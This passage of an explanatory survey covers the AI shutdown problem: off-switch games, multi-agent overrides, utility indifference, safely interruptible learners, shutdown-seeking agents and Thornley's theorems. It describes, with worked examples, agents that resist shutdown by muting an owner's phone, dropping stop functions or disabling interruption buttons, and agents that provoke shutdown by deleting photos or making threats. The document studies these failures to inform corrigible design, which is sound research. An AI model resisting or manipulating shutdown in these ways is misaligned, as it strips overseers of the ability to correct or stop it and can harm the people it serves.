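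Her answers are ideal for modern code but wrong for legacy code, which she refuses on the system where it would work and approves on the system where it would fail. The robot does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4, higher than with any other pair of strategies. In one case in four, the robot runs code that she would have refused, although she is perfectly rational.

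This breaks one of Carey and Everitt's four conditions for reliable shutdown, that the robot knows what the human has observed. Here the robot doesn't know her version, so it can't tell whether a refusal would save her computer or leave her files undeleted.

In the model, the override benefits her because it raises her average payoff from 1 to 1.75. But the robot could do better by telling her which kind of code it has. She would then approve the code only when it matched her system, which would raise her average payoff to (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the robot could leave every decision to her. Garber and colleagues prove this in general for a robot that can tell the human everything it has observed. So the override is best only when the robot can't tell her what it has observed. They also warn that a model's payoffs may leave out things a person cares about, in which case avoiding shutdown to maximise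 them may not be good for her.

### Why informing the human can reduce deference

If one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, the better-informed player can make every decision. When that player is the human, the robot loses nothing by asking, because she could follow any rule that the robot could. Garber and colleagues add, in the version published in 2025, that a player with no useful information of its own can do no better than defer. When the robot is better informed, it never needs to ask, because it can work out what she would say and act on that. This holds even if neither player knows the whole truth. The result is uncomfortable for anyone relying on shutdown as a last resort, because a robot that wrongly believes it knows everything the human knows will also conclude that it doesn't need to ask.

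These two extremes suggest that a robot should defer more if the human learns more, but Garber and colleagues show that it may defer less. In a variant of the File Deletion Game, the human has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability, and the robot has code of type A or type B:

| Human's version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that she can see only whether her version starts with 1 or 2. If it starts with 1, she refuses because the code is worth −0.75 on average, and if it starts with 2, she approves. The robot's best strategy is to ask every time, which gives an average payoff of 1.

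Now suppose she can see the full version number. She refuses on version 1.0 and approves on the other two. These answers are always right for type B, but for type A they block a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and allow a loss of 2 on version 1.1. Type A's payoffs for the three versions add up to 1 if the robot asks and 2 if it runs the code without asking, so it asks only about type B. With the human better informed, the average payoff rises to 4/3, even though the robot consults her half as often. If it still asked every time, the average would be 7/6.

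Giving a robot less information can also make it defer less. In another example, a robot fixes bugs for a programmer. Its help is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice when there are few, some or many bugs. For an expert the values are −4, −1 and 2, because the robot sometimes introduces new bugs. Only the programmer knows how skilled she is. A robot that can tell the three amounts apart asks her when there are few or some bugs, and goes ahead when there are many because both novices and experts gain. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it goes ahead in both cases, because even an expert gains on average. It then asks a third of the time instead of two-thirds, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 10/6. A designer who limited a robot's information to make it more deferential could therefore make it less so.

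Garber and colleagues also claim that letting the robot send the human a message can make it ask less often, if the message is too short to convey everything it knows. (In their printed example, asking every time actually ties with asking less often, but shrinking two of the penalties by a tenth breaks the tie in favour of their claim.)

Part of the explanation is that the human can learn something from being asked a question. If she knows that the robot asks only about modern code, she can infer from a question that it has modern code, much as Tong's warehouse robot warned the operator about the shelf by asking a question. But this isn't the whole explanation, because the results about informing the human more and the robot less also hold for a human who never draws such inferences. Giving such a human more information can even lower the average payoff, so the robot may have a reason to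 keep her uninformed.

These examples prove that such reversals are possible, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often this happens in practice. They also show that finding the best pair of strategies is computationally hard in general, so real people and robots might not find it.

### When the robot's model is wrong

A robot can have plenty of doubt about what the human wants and still ignore her, if its doubt doesn't include the possibility that matters. Carey demonstrates this with a robot that chooses between a safe task, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one. The risky task is worth

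2 − 52θ

where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. So the risky task is worth either 2 or −50. The robot tries to learn θ from her orders.

In one robot out of ten, a programmer got a sign wrong, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It is still uncertain about θ, but it values the risky task at either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so nothing the human does can make it choose the safe task. In 5% of runs, the robot is faulty and the risky task is actually worth −50. Those runs lower the average payoff by 2.5. No run is worth more than 2, so the other 95% add at most 1.9, and the human would do better without any robot.

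Now suppose she can send a shutdown command after the robot has started the risky task but before it has done any harm. The faulty robot values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 2 or 54, so it carries on. In the folder example, the human's refusal changed the robot's estimate, but the faulty robot learns nothing from her command. It thinks carrying on is better for her whether θ is 0 or 1, so it treats the command as a slip.

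This override is an error. The human had a good reason to ask the robot to stop, and she loses 50 because it didn't. The robot can't detect the error because its own calculation puts the result above 0 whatever θ is. Carey notes that an incorrect starting belief about the human's goals can cause the same problem with trivial changes to the example.

He also thinks that errors like this are realistic. For doubt alone to make a robot accept shutdown, the robot has to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Nobody can compute with every possible world and goal, so designers will have to use approximations. Those would need to be free of bugs and suitable for every future situation in which the robot's values might be wrong.

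Carey first tries a robot that is hard-coded to obey shutdown commands and otherwise works as before. The human can order the safe task and then send a shutdown command to any robot that starts the risky one. She gets 1 from each sound robot and 0 from each faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the robot knows about the hard-coding, so if another route to the risky task avoids the point where the command works, a faulty robot will take it, and the human again loses 50 in 5% of runs.

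The small, verified shutdown module that Carey prefers would therefore work only if the rest of the system met three conditions, even when it contained serious errors:

- The module can override the system's actions when it detects a shutdown command.
- The system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
- The system has some small incentive to keep the module.

The first condition is largely an engineering matter. The other two concern what the robot wants, so meeting them means solving much of the original shutdown problem, though without requiring the robot to have the right beliefs about the human. Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe systems that meet all three within the assistance game framework, but he doesn't describe one.

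### When the robot doesn't value learning

The off-switch game's main result resembles Good's theorem, which shows that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Neth gives two arguments for why a robot might nevertheless refuse to defer. One drops Good's assumptions that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. The other keeps those assumptions but drops the assumption that the robot has perfect access to the human's preferences.

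Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In risk-weighted expected utility, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, an agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. An agent that squares those chances is cautious, because squaring makes them smaller and so gives the possible improvements less weight.

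For example, suppose that deleting a folder is equally likely to be worth +10 or −100, and that the owner gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. The value of asking her is

- 0.475 × 10 − 0.025 × 100 = 2.25 for a robot that maximises expected utility, and
- −100 + 0.975² × 100 + 0.475² × 10 ≈ −2.7 for the cautious robot.

The ordinary robot asks, while the cautious one shuts itself off, which is worth 0, rather than risk a mistaken yes. So in this example, avoiding learning makes the robot stop too readily, not delete the folder against the owner's wishes. If she cares only about the average, she loses 2.25, but if she is as cautious as the robot, she would agree with its choice. Neth thinks designers could reasonably want agents that share people's caution, and notes that agents whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers can prefer not to learn too.

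Good's theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update by conditionalization, which means that after learning something, it adopts exactly the probabilities it previously assigned on the supposition that it would learn this. Neth points out that following this rule exactly is NP-hard, so in practice no known method is fast in every large case. Even approximating it is NP-hard. An advanced robot would probably realise that its own updating could go wrong. Any chance of this, however small, creates some situations in which maximising expected utility means turning down free information. If the robot's doubts about itself are accurate, turning the information down serves the human by the model's standard. But if it underrates its ability to learn, it needlessly gives up useful corrections.

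These points about the decision-maker matter little in the basic game. If the human is rational and her answer always takes effect, waiting gives her the better of U and 0. That is at least as good as acting or shutting off in every possible case, so even a robot that cares a great deal about the worst case will accept waiting. The robot doesn't need to update its beliefs correctly either, because the human makes the decision. These points matter more when her answer could be misleading, or when the robot has to work out how to act on it.

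### When the robot can't be sure what she said

Neth's other argument concerns misleading signals. Rob, the assistant that wants to book a hotel for Alice, might mishear her. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is between −10 and 90, so booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. Now suppose there is a probability ε that Rob hears "yes" as "no" or the reverse. Asking is worth

40.5 × (1 − ε) − 0.5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε

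which is less than 40 if ε is above about 1.2%. A small amount of noise on the line is enough to make Rob book the hotel without asking, although Alice herself never makes a mistake.

If Rob's estimate of the noise is right, Alice is slightly better off on average when he doesn't ask, gaining about 0.3 at an error rate of 2%. Rob could do better by asking three times and going with the majority. If the errors are independent, that reduces the error rate to about 0.1%, and asking is again better than booking at once. The remedy is to make the channel more reliable, which is usually easier than making the human more reliable.

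A robot that hears the human perfectly may still not know what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that if one action is optimal for two different goals, seeing a perfectly rational human take it can leave the robot unsure which goal she has. Suppose an email robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want her newsletters archived or to want them out of her inbox, with no preference between archiving and deleting them. She archives one. She would certainly do this if she wanted them archived, and would do it half the time if she had no preference, so the robot's belief that she wants them archived rises from 50% to 67%. The robot now has good reason to ask her, because if it acts on its best guess instead, it may get her goal wrong even though she made no mistake.

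### When there is more than one agent

Agents that would each defer to a human on their own may override her when they are together. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of a firm with two advertising campaigns, where each campaign has its own agent and one marketing manager oversees both. An agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign.

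Let u₁ and u₂ be the values of running only campaign 1 and only campaign 2. If both run, they share a budget, and the total value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign's value (mean 0.48) and pessimistic about the other's (mean −0.48), and both beliefs have a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true values but is noisily rational, with β = 1.

If the other campaign has been scrapped, each agent prefers to wait, since waiting is worth 0.49 and launching is worth 0.48. When both campaigns are possible, the agents expect these payoffs, with agent 1's estimate first in each cell:

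| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents plan to wait. Agent 1 would get 0.41 by launching and 0.39 by waiting, so it launches. Agent 2 now expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Neither agent can then do better by changing only its own move, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is the only one in which the agents don't choose at random.

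An agent that waits leaves the manager free to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Launching first takes that option away from her. Each agent's launch is its best reply to the other, but when both launch, each expects a worse result than the roughly 0.4 it expected if both waited, so together they make a mistake by overriding her. The override also depends on the manager making mistakes. If she always chose the best option left to her, each agent would do at least as well by waiting, whatever the other did.

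The trouble comes from the shared budget. If the value of running both campaigns were simply u₁ + u₂, agents that defer alone would also defer together. A noisily rational manager would choose to run both with a probability proportional to

e^((u₁ + u₂)/β) = e^(u₁/β) × e^(u₂/β)

so her decision about one campaign would be independent of her decision about the other. Whatever agent 2 did would add the same amount to each of agent 1's options, and agent 1 would choose as if it were alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of agents.

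For other ways of combining the values, they look at what agent 1 adds when agent 2 is going to launch anyway. In the advertising example, that is

z = (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂

As in the single-agent case, agent 1 waits only if the mean of its belief about z is no further from zero than the variance divided by 2β. The mean is 0.384 and the variance is 0.32, so the limit is 0.16 and agent 1 launches. Its pessimism about the other campaign favours launching its own, and the shared budget also reduces its doubt about how much its own campaign will add.

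An agent can also override the human when the value of two agents acting together differs slightly from the sum of their separate values. Suppose an agent expects 0.4 from its own campaign, with a standard deviation of 1, and running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15. If the agent acts alone, the expected value is below the limit of 0.5, so it waits for the human. If it expects the other agent to launch, its campaign is worth 0.55, so it launches too. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures with several other ways of combining the values, and conclude that a group rarely defers as reliably as its members do. The conference paper plots the failures for only one of these ways.

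They suggest designing systems so that the agents' contributions come close to simply adding up. The firm might do this by giving each campaign its own fixed budget, provided that the campaigns don't compete for the same customers. Another suggestion is to reward agents for coordinating on waiting. Their model doesn't let the agents communicate, move one after the other, or learn from each other's behaviour, and any of these could help or make matters worse. (Tests on groups of language-model agents come later.)

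An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues gives an example where trust would be enough. Two nations have AI systems that respond to cyberattacks, and each system would wait for its own government if it were alone. If both wait, each nation gets 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. A system that expects the other to wait will also wait, since 6 is better than 4, but one that expects the other to act will act too, since 3 is better than 2. If the nations could convince each other that their systems would wait, neither would gain by breaking the agreement. Such a promise wouldn't hold between the advertising agents, because agent 1 would still expect to gain 0.02 by launching.

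## Can an agent be rewarded for shutting down without coming to seek it?

A designer who doesn't want to rely on an agent's doubts can reward it whenever it shuts down on command, but the size of the reward is hard to set. If the reward is too small, an email agent may still mute its owner's phone to avoid being shut down, and if it is too large, the agent may provoke her into shutting it down.

In Nalisnick's lecture, the payoff takes the form of a shutdown utility that applies only after a command. The agent gets c₊ if it then shuts down and a smaller amount, c₋, if it does anything else. Soares and colleagues likewise give the agent a utility function in two parts, and a shutdown button determines which part applies:

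- U_N, for normal work, if nobody presses the button
- U_S, for shutting down, if somebody does

This works well once the command arrives. The value of the unfinished work no longer counts, so the agent compares c₊ with c₋ and shuts down, even if it has badly overestimated its plan's value. The problem arises before the command, while the agent can still influence whether anyone gives it.

### A payoff of 90, 100 or 110

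Suppose an email agent values its remaining work at 100 and thinks there is a 20% chance that its owner will send a shutdown command. It can work normally, mute her phone so that no command gets through, or start deleting her photos, which raises the chance of a command to 90%. Muting the phone or deleting photos takes a little time, which lowers the value of the work to 99.

| Shutdown payoff | Work normally | Mute the phone | Delete photos |
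|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 98 | 99 | 90.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 99.9 |
| 110 | 102 | 99 | 108.9 |

With a payoff of 90, working normally is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98, so the agent mutes the phone. With a payoff of 110, deleting photos is worth 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 110 = 108.9, so the agent deletes them. Only a payoff of 100 removes any gain from changing the chance of a command.

(Nalisnick's slides say that the agent will avoid shutdown if c₋ is too small. In his model c₋ shouldn't matter, because an agent that shuts down on command never receives it. The comparison that matters is between c₊ and the value of the work.)

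In this example the payoff could be slightly off without doing any harm, because the tricks have a price. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will prevent the command if the payoff is below

v − pχ/δ

where

- v is the value of the work after the trick,
- χ is the value that the trick uses up,
- p is the chance that no command comes if the agent works normally, and
- δ is how much the trick raises that chance.

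Here the limit is 99 − (0.8 × 1)/0.2 = 95. If muting the phone used up only 0.1, the limit would be 99.5. The less a trick uses up, the closer the payoff has to be to 100, and a more capable agent will probably find tricks that use up less.

No fixed payoff stays balanced for long. After an hour the agent may have sorted most of the mail, leaving work worth only 30. A payoff of 100 then gives it a reason to provoke its owner into shutting it down. If she gives it another inbox, raising the value of the remaining work to 200, the same payoff gives it a reason to mute her phone. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that wins the lottery and so has much more to lose by shutting down. To choose the right payoff in advance, a designer would have to know what the agent's best plan will be worth at every moment. Arbital's article *Utility indifference* points out that designers can't foresee this.

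### A payoff that adjusts itself

Utility indifference, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, replaces the fixed payoff with one that changes along with the agent's prospects. In the version that Soares and colleagues study, the designer adds a correcting term, f, to the shutdown utility. It depends on the agent's first action, a₁:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The first part compensates the agent for all the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second part subtracts what it expects from the shutdown utility.

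Suppose U_S gives 10 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. If the remaining work is worth 100, f is 90, so shutting down on command is worth 10 + 90 = 100. If another inbox raises the value of the work to 200, f rises to 190 and shutting down on command is worth 200.

The agent still shuts down when the command comes, because by then f is the same whatever it does next. Shutting down gives it 10 + 90 and carrying on gives it 0 + 90. Before the command, it expects the same utility whether or not the command comes, so the expected utility of its first action is simply

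E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁]

Muting the phone and deleting photos are now each worth 99, and working normally is worth 100. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't give up any value in its normal work just to change the chance of a shutdown command.

### Why it neglects the switch

An indifferent agent neglects its switch because of the correcting term. Suppose the email agent is writing a helper program to do part of the job. Giving the helper a stop function would take time worth 0.1. Without one, the helper would keep deleting mail after a shutdown command, an outcome worth −500 under U_S.

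| | Helper with a stop function | Helper without one |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work if no command comes | 99.9 | 100 |
| Shutdown utility if a command comes | 10 | −500 |
| Correcting term | 89.9 | 600 |
| Total if a command comes | 99.9 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the stop function. It would do the same if U_S scored the result at −5 million, because the correcting term subtracts the shutdown utility and so cancels the whole loss. Arbital's advice is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". An agent that can rewrite its own code may remove its shutdown function for the same reason.

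Carey found a related weakness in a simple form of indifference, where the payoff for shutting down equals what the agent expects once it reaches the point where people can stop it. If avoiding that point is slightly worse for its work, the agent goes through it and lets people shut it down. But it may still have a reason to avoid that point, or to turn itself into an agent without a shutdown button.

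Soares and colleagues consider this fault hard to fix. They want the agent to preserve the switch and otherwise do its normal work, but it isn't clear how much of that work it should sacrifice for the switch. An agent that put the switch above everything else might use up its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes access to the switch a separate value and ranks it above the task. That gives the agent a reason to write the stop function, but a strict ranking doesn't limit how much work the agent may sacrifice for the switch, so the design needs another way to prevent endless checking.

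### Planning as if nobody will press the button

The formula for the indifferent agent's expected utility doesn't include the chance that someone will press the shutdown button. Until the agent learns whether the button has been pressed, it acts exactly like an agent that has only its normal goal and is certain nobody will press it.

Suppose the agent is moving its owner's mail to a new account. It could copy everything before deleting the originals, which is worth 99, or move the messages one by one, which is faster and worth 100. If the owner stops it halfway, the slower method leaves her old account intact, while the faster one leaves her mail split between two accounts. The agent picks the faster method even if it is 90% sure that she will stop it.

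Nalisnick lists this as a limitation, because designers may want the agent to consider that a human can switch it off. He adds that indifference relies on a human who always inspects the agent's first decision. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) treat the same feature as potentially useful. They call it "effective disbelief", meaning the agent behaves as if some event could never happen, and it is one of the goals of their methods.

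The disbelief also creates a strange incentive. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility from just watching the toss is 5. The agent could instead build a mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, which makes the expected utility given no press 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if pressing the button after bad news would prevent the bad news.

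The proof that the agent won't sacrifice any work to change the chance of a press doesn't rule this out. The arm is valuable because it makes the press coincide with tails, so the agent would gain nothing from an arm that pressed the button at random.

An email agent that reasoned this way would take terrible gambles. Suppose a risky shortcut has a 1% chance of doing the job brilliantly, worth 150, and a 99% chance of wiping the inbox, worth −1,000. The normal method is worth 100. The agent could first set up a rule to send itself a shutdown command if the shortcut fails. Counting only the cases where no command arrives, the agent would value the shortcut at 150 and choose it over the normal method, even though the shortcut is worth about −990 on average.

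An agent designed to be indifferent to the shutdown command can still end up both provoking it and preventing it. If the agent can't send the command itself, it might commit to doing damage whenever it is disappointed, so that people will shut it down. If it expects its programmers to stop it after what it considers very good news, it has a reason to change the programmers.

Soares and colleagues think these gambles may be fixable if the agent considers what its actions would cause, instead of what is likely given that nobody presses the button. Arbital describes several attempts. One makes the agent treat the chance of a press as fixed, for example at 25%. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, this agent commits to pressing the button only if the asteroid hits, and then behaves as if the chance of a hit had dropped to 25%. Another attempt, by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor,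 has the agent ignore whatever causes the press, so it should have no reason to build the arm. According to Arbital, this agent might misjudge the real world because it can no longer account for correlations between the button and other things.

In 2026, *The Veto Variable* still described stable indifference as an unsolved design problem. Hudson claims to meet all but one of the requirements that Soares and colleagues set for the shutdown problem, and to address the last, which concerns new agents, with an extension.

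### Agents that don't learn from being stopped

The agents described so far reason about their switch in advance, but an agent can also learn to avoid being stopped through trial and error. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human must shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the job, going outside earns it only about 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay in and sort boxes. In other settings, it might learn to disable the shutdown button.

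Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn what it would have learned if nobody had ever interrupted it, and they call such an agent safely interruptible. Their method temporarily overrides the robot's choice of action, so that the learning algorithm treats the stop as the robot's own decision.

Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value of each action and update that estimate after every step. Q-learning updates its estimate for going outside using the value of the best action available there, which is to carry a box. That value is still 1 even if a human has just forced the robot to stop, so the estimate doesn't fall. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually took next. Half the time that was the forced stop, so the estimate drifts towards 0.5. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change,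 which is to update its estimate using an action the robot would have chosen for itself.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that, under standard assumptions, Q-learning and the modified Sarsa still learn the best behaviour for the original task. They prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that no real computer could run. This agent can learn to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, and they offer it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down.

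The proofs require the agent to ignore some presses of the button while it is learning, because an agent that people interrupt too often may never explore enough to learn its task. In one suitable schedule for Q-learning, the chance that a press takes effect rises as 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in that situation, so it reaches 90% after a hundred visits and 99% after ten thousand. The schedule for the idealised agent is slower, and that agent still ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the chance could rise faster. Carey and Everitt, by contrast, require the agent to obey with certainty.

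They also assume that the designer has given the agent the correct reward. The button in their model protects the robot and its surroundings while the robot learns the right task, but people most need a last resort when the agent has the wrong task.

Arbital's more basic criticism is that these agents accept interruption because their learning method doesn't account for it. Q-learning assumes that the agent will always take the best action, which leaves out the possibility of interruption. A more general agent could work out that shutdown would leave its goal unfinished, even if it had never been shut down. The proofs also don't cover agents that can modify themselves. According to Arbital, news reports presented the paper as a general solution for building off switches into AI, though apparently neither author had claimed that.

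Even for simple agents, whether they learn to avoid interruption depends on how people carry it out. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. One tile on the way has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent, and stepping on a button disables the interruption. The agent gets the highest reward by using the button, but the designers want it to leave the button alone. Q-learning is safely interruptible if the interruption overrides the agent's action. If the interruption holds the agent in place instead, the agent learns about it as part of its environment and can learn to disable it.

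Orseau and Armstrong recognise that an agent shouldn't always ignore the possibility of being stopped. If people shut a robot down at two every morning, it should accept this and put down whatever it is carrying beforehand. They think this may require a completely different solution.

### Agents whose only goal is to be shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) deliberately give an agent the goal that other designers try to avoid. Its only final goal is to be shut down. Its owner makes it useful by blocking shutdown until it has done some work. For example, an email agent might need a code to switch itself off, and its owner would release the code once the inbox was sorted.

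They argue that shutting down is a safer goal than most. It is easier to define than human flourishing. Shutdown could mean, for instance, using less than a certain amount of computing power. Developers could train for it by rewarding an agent whenever it shuts itself down. This training could still go wrong if the agent learned to value pressing its shutdown button instead of shutting down, because it might then disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it.

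The goal of shutting down also has a natural end. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, so it may keep counting them and making spares, using more and more resources. An agent that has shut down can't do any of this. It could still cause harm beforehand. One reader of the draft Goldstein and Robinson posted online in 2023 suggested that an agent seeking permanent shutdown might first disempower humanity so that nobody could turn it back on. In reply to a similar worry, Goldstein and Robinson argue that such an attempt would be riskier for the agent than simply shutting down, because people might stop it from reaching its goal.

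Goldstein and Robinson think the biggest advantage of giving an agent the goal of being shut down may be that the goal works as a tripwire. Suppose developers are worried that an agent will learn to hack. They lock its shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer to open the safe in return for work. If the agent learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, which ends the danger and shows the developers that it had learned to hack. The goal does give the agent a reason to learn this dangerous skill, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that most other goals would too, and that this agent would use the skill only to shut down. The tripwire works only if hacking into the safe is the agent's easiest way to get shut down.

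Finishing its job often won't be the agent's easiest way to get shut down, because people also shut down agents that behave badly. Soares and colleagues feared an agent that does harm so that its programmers will press the shutdown button, and Goldstein and Robinson propose to build exactly this kind of agent. A reader of the draft adds that for most of the difficult jobs people would want such an agent to do, causing a disaster would be far easier than finishing the job.

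The same reader compares two agents that threaten to blow up a building. One wants $100 for a staple factory and the other wants to be shut down. The first has some reason not to make the threat, because people can respond by switching it off, and then it would make no staples. Switching off the second gives it what it wanted, so the shutdown command still stops the agent but no longer deters the threat. Someone else suggests that people should commit to shutting the agent down as soon as it makes a plausible threat. That would limit the damage, but it would also teach the agent that threats work.

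In the 2023 draft, Goldstein and Robinson replied that successful manipulation would do no significant harm, since it would only lead to the agent shutting down. This overlooks the harm the agent might do to get itself shut down. The published version takes the objection more seriously and treats it as a problem of designing the agent's environment. If an agent that should be drawing cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, its developers can start again with a new version and make misbehaviour less rewarding than work.

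One way to do that is a "slow shutdown". Suppose the email agent needs six hours to sort an inbox, but could get itself shut down in ten minutes by deleting photos. Its owner could respond to the deletions by cutting its computing power until it was almost off and couldn't speed up the shutdown, then waiting a day before shutting it down completely. If the agent expects this, sorting the inbox is the quicker way to shut down. The draft also suggested separate buttons for a "happy" and a "sad" shutdown, so people could threaten a manipulative agent with the sad one.

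These replies are reasonable for photos and disturbing pictures, but much weaker if the agent's first attempt to provoke people is a catastrophe, because the developers then can't adjust the design and try again. The agent could also plan around a slow shutdown, for instance by setting a timer to delete more photos unless its owner switched it off completely. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it might be impossible to design suitable surroundings for a superintelligent agent, but they doubt that anyone could easily show this.

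An agent can also have good reasons for asking people to stop it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that an agent should never cause a shutdown request, because it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown if its actions would otherwise cause a catastrophe. An email agent helps its owner if it tells her that it can no longer distinguish junk from contracts and asks her to stop it. This agent asks for shutdown to avoid harm, whereas a shutdown-seeking agent may cause harm in order to be shut down.

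Goldstein and Robinson admit that their agent may not be corrigible. It would accept shutdown but might resist having its goal changed, because a different goal would make it less likely to shut down. Perez reports that Vincent Conitzer also proposed, in March 2026, building an AI whose primary goal is to be switched off.

Even if a shutdown-seeking agent never harms anyone, it may keep switching itself off before it has done much work. Goldstein and Robinson, like Thornley, worry that this would lead some companies to choose less safe agents. They suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only during development, to test whether the development process is safe, and then releasing agents with ordinary goals. The released agents would have no reason to manipulate people into shutting them down, but they would lack the tripwire and, like any agent with work to finish, could have a reason to resist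 a shutdown command.

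## Can obedience to shutdown be built in without relying on doubt?

An agent that values shutdown too little tries to prevent the shutdown command, and one that values it too much tries to provoke it. Thornley proves in three theorems that both faults arise from ordinary features of a competent agent. The theorems apply even if the agent has no doubt about its goal, so they help show what a design without doubt would have to change.

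### Three theorems about wanting to stay on or stop

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. The agent's choice affects only the chance of a press, and a press shuts the agent down at once. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when nobody presses the button, and to cause one if it prefers being shut down.

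The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would do after each action and valuing the action accordingly.
3. It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.
4. It doesn't care how probability is divided between outcomes that it considers equally good.
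5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
6. It prefers one outcome to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

The result depends mostly on the last assumption. An email agent that prefers finishing its job to shutting down also prefers a 95% chance of finishing to an 80% chance. If muting its owner's phone raises its chance from 80% to 95% and has no downside, the agent will mute the phone, even if its preference for finishing is very slight.

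An agent could escape the theorem by having no preference either way, but the Second Theorem suggests that useful agents rarely lack a preference. It keeps assumptions 1 and 5 and adds completeness, meaning that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or considers them equally good.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts. Suppose it considers four facts in a short run exactly as good as two in a long run. Then it must prefer five facts in a short run to two in a long run, and three facts in a long run to four in a short run. Each short run can therefore be as good as at most one long run. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, at most 6 leave the agent indifferent. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to tamper with the button.

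The First Theorem assumes that tampering takes no time or effort, but in practice it usually does. The Third Theorem shows that this won't always deter an agent patient enough to be useful. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts in the next step than 50 in this one, which takes little patience. If it expects people to shut it down after this step, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and find the 101 in the next step.

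How much the agent gives up depends on how much it values later work. If a fact in the next step counts for a tenth as much as a fact now, the agent will sacrifice at most 10 facts to save 101. If it counts for nine-tenths as much, the agent will sacrifice up to 90. An agent that prefers shutdown will likewise sacrifice more to cause shutdown if it is more patient.

A designer could train an impatient agent by giving it less reward for later work. Thornley thinks this has some promise, but an agent that gives little weight to later steps is bad at any job that needs preparation. The designer would have to make sure that tampering always required a greater sacrifice than the agent would make.

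### Which assumption could a designer break?

An agent that reliably leaves its button alone must break at least one of the theorems' assumptions. For each assumption, Thornley asks whether developers could train a useful agent to break it, and whether doing so would keep the agent from interfering with the button. He finds none for which both answers are clearly yes. For example, an agent that couldn't think one step ahead would be useless. Utility indifference breaks the first assumption, but it has the faults that Soares and colleagues found.

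The third assumption looks the easiest to break, because developers could train the agent to dislike tampering with the button. For example, they could lower its reward whenever it blocks a person's path to the button. Thornley doubts they could be confident in the result. The agent might learn to dislike only the tricks it was punished for, and still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Its dislike might also be strong enough to prevent tampering in training, but not when the agent has an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal.

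### A request to stop as evidence of harm

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad replies that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked.

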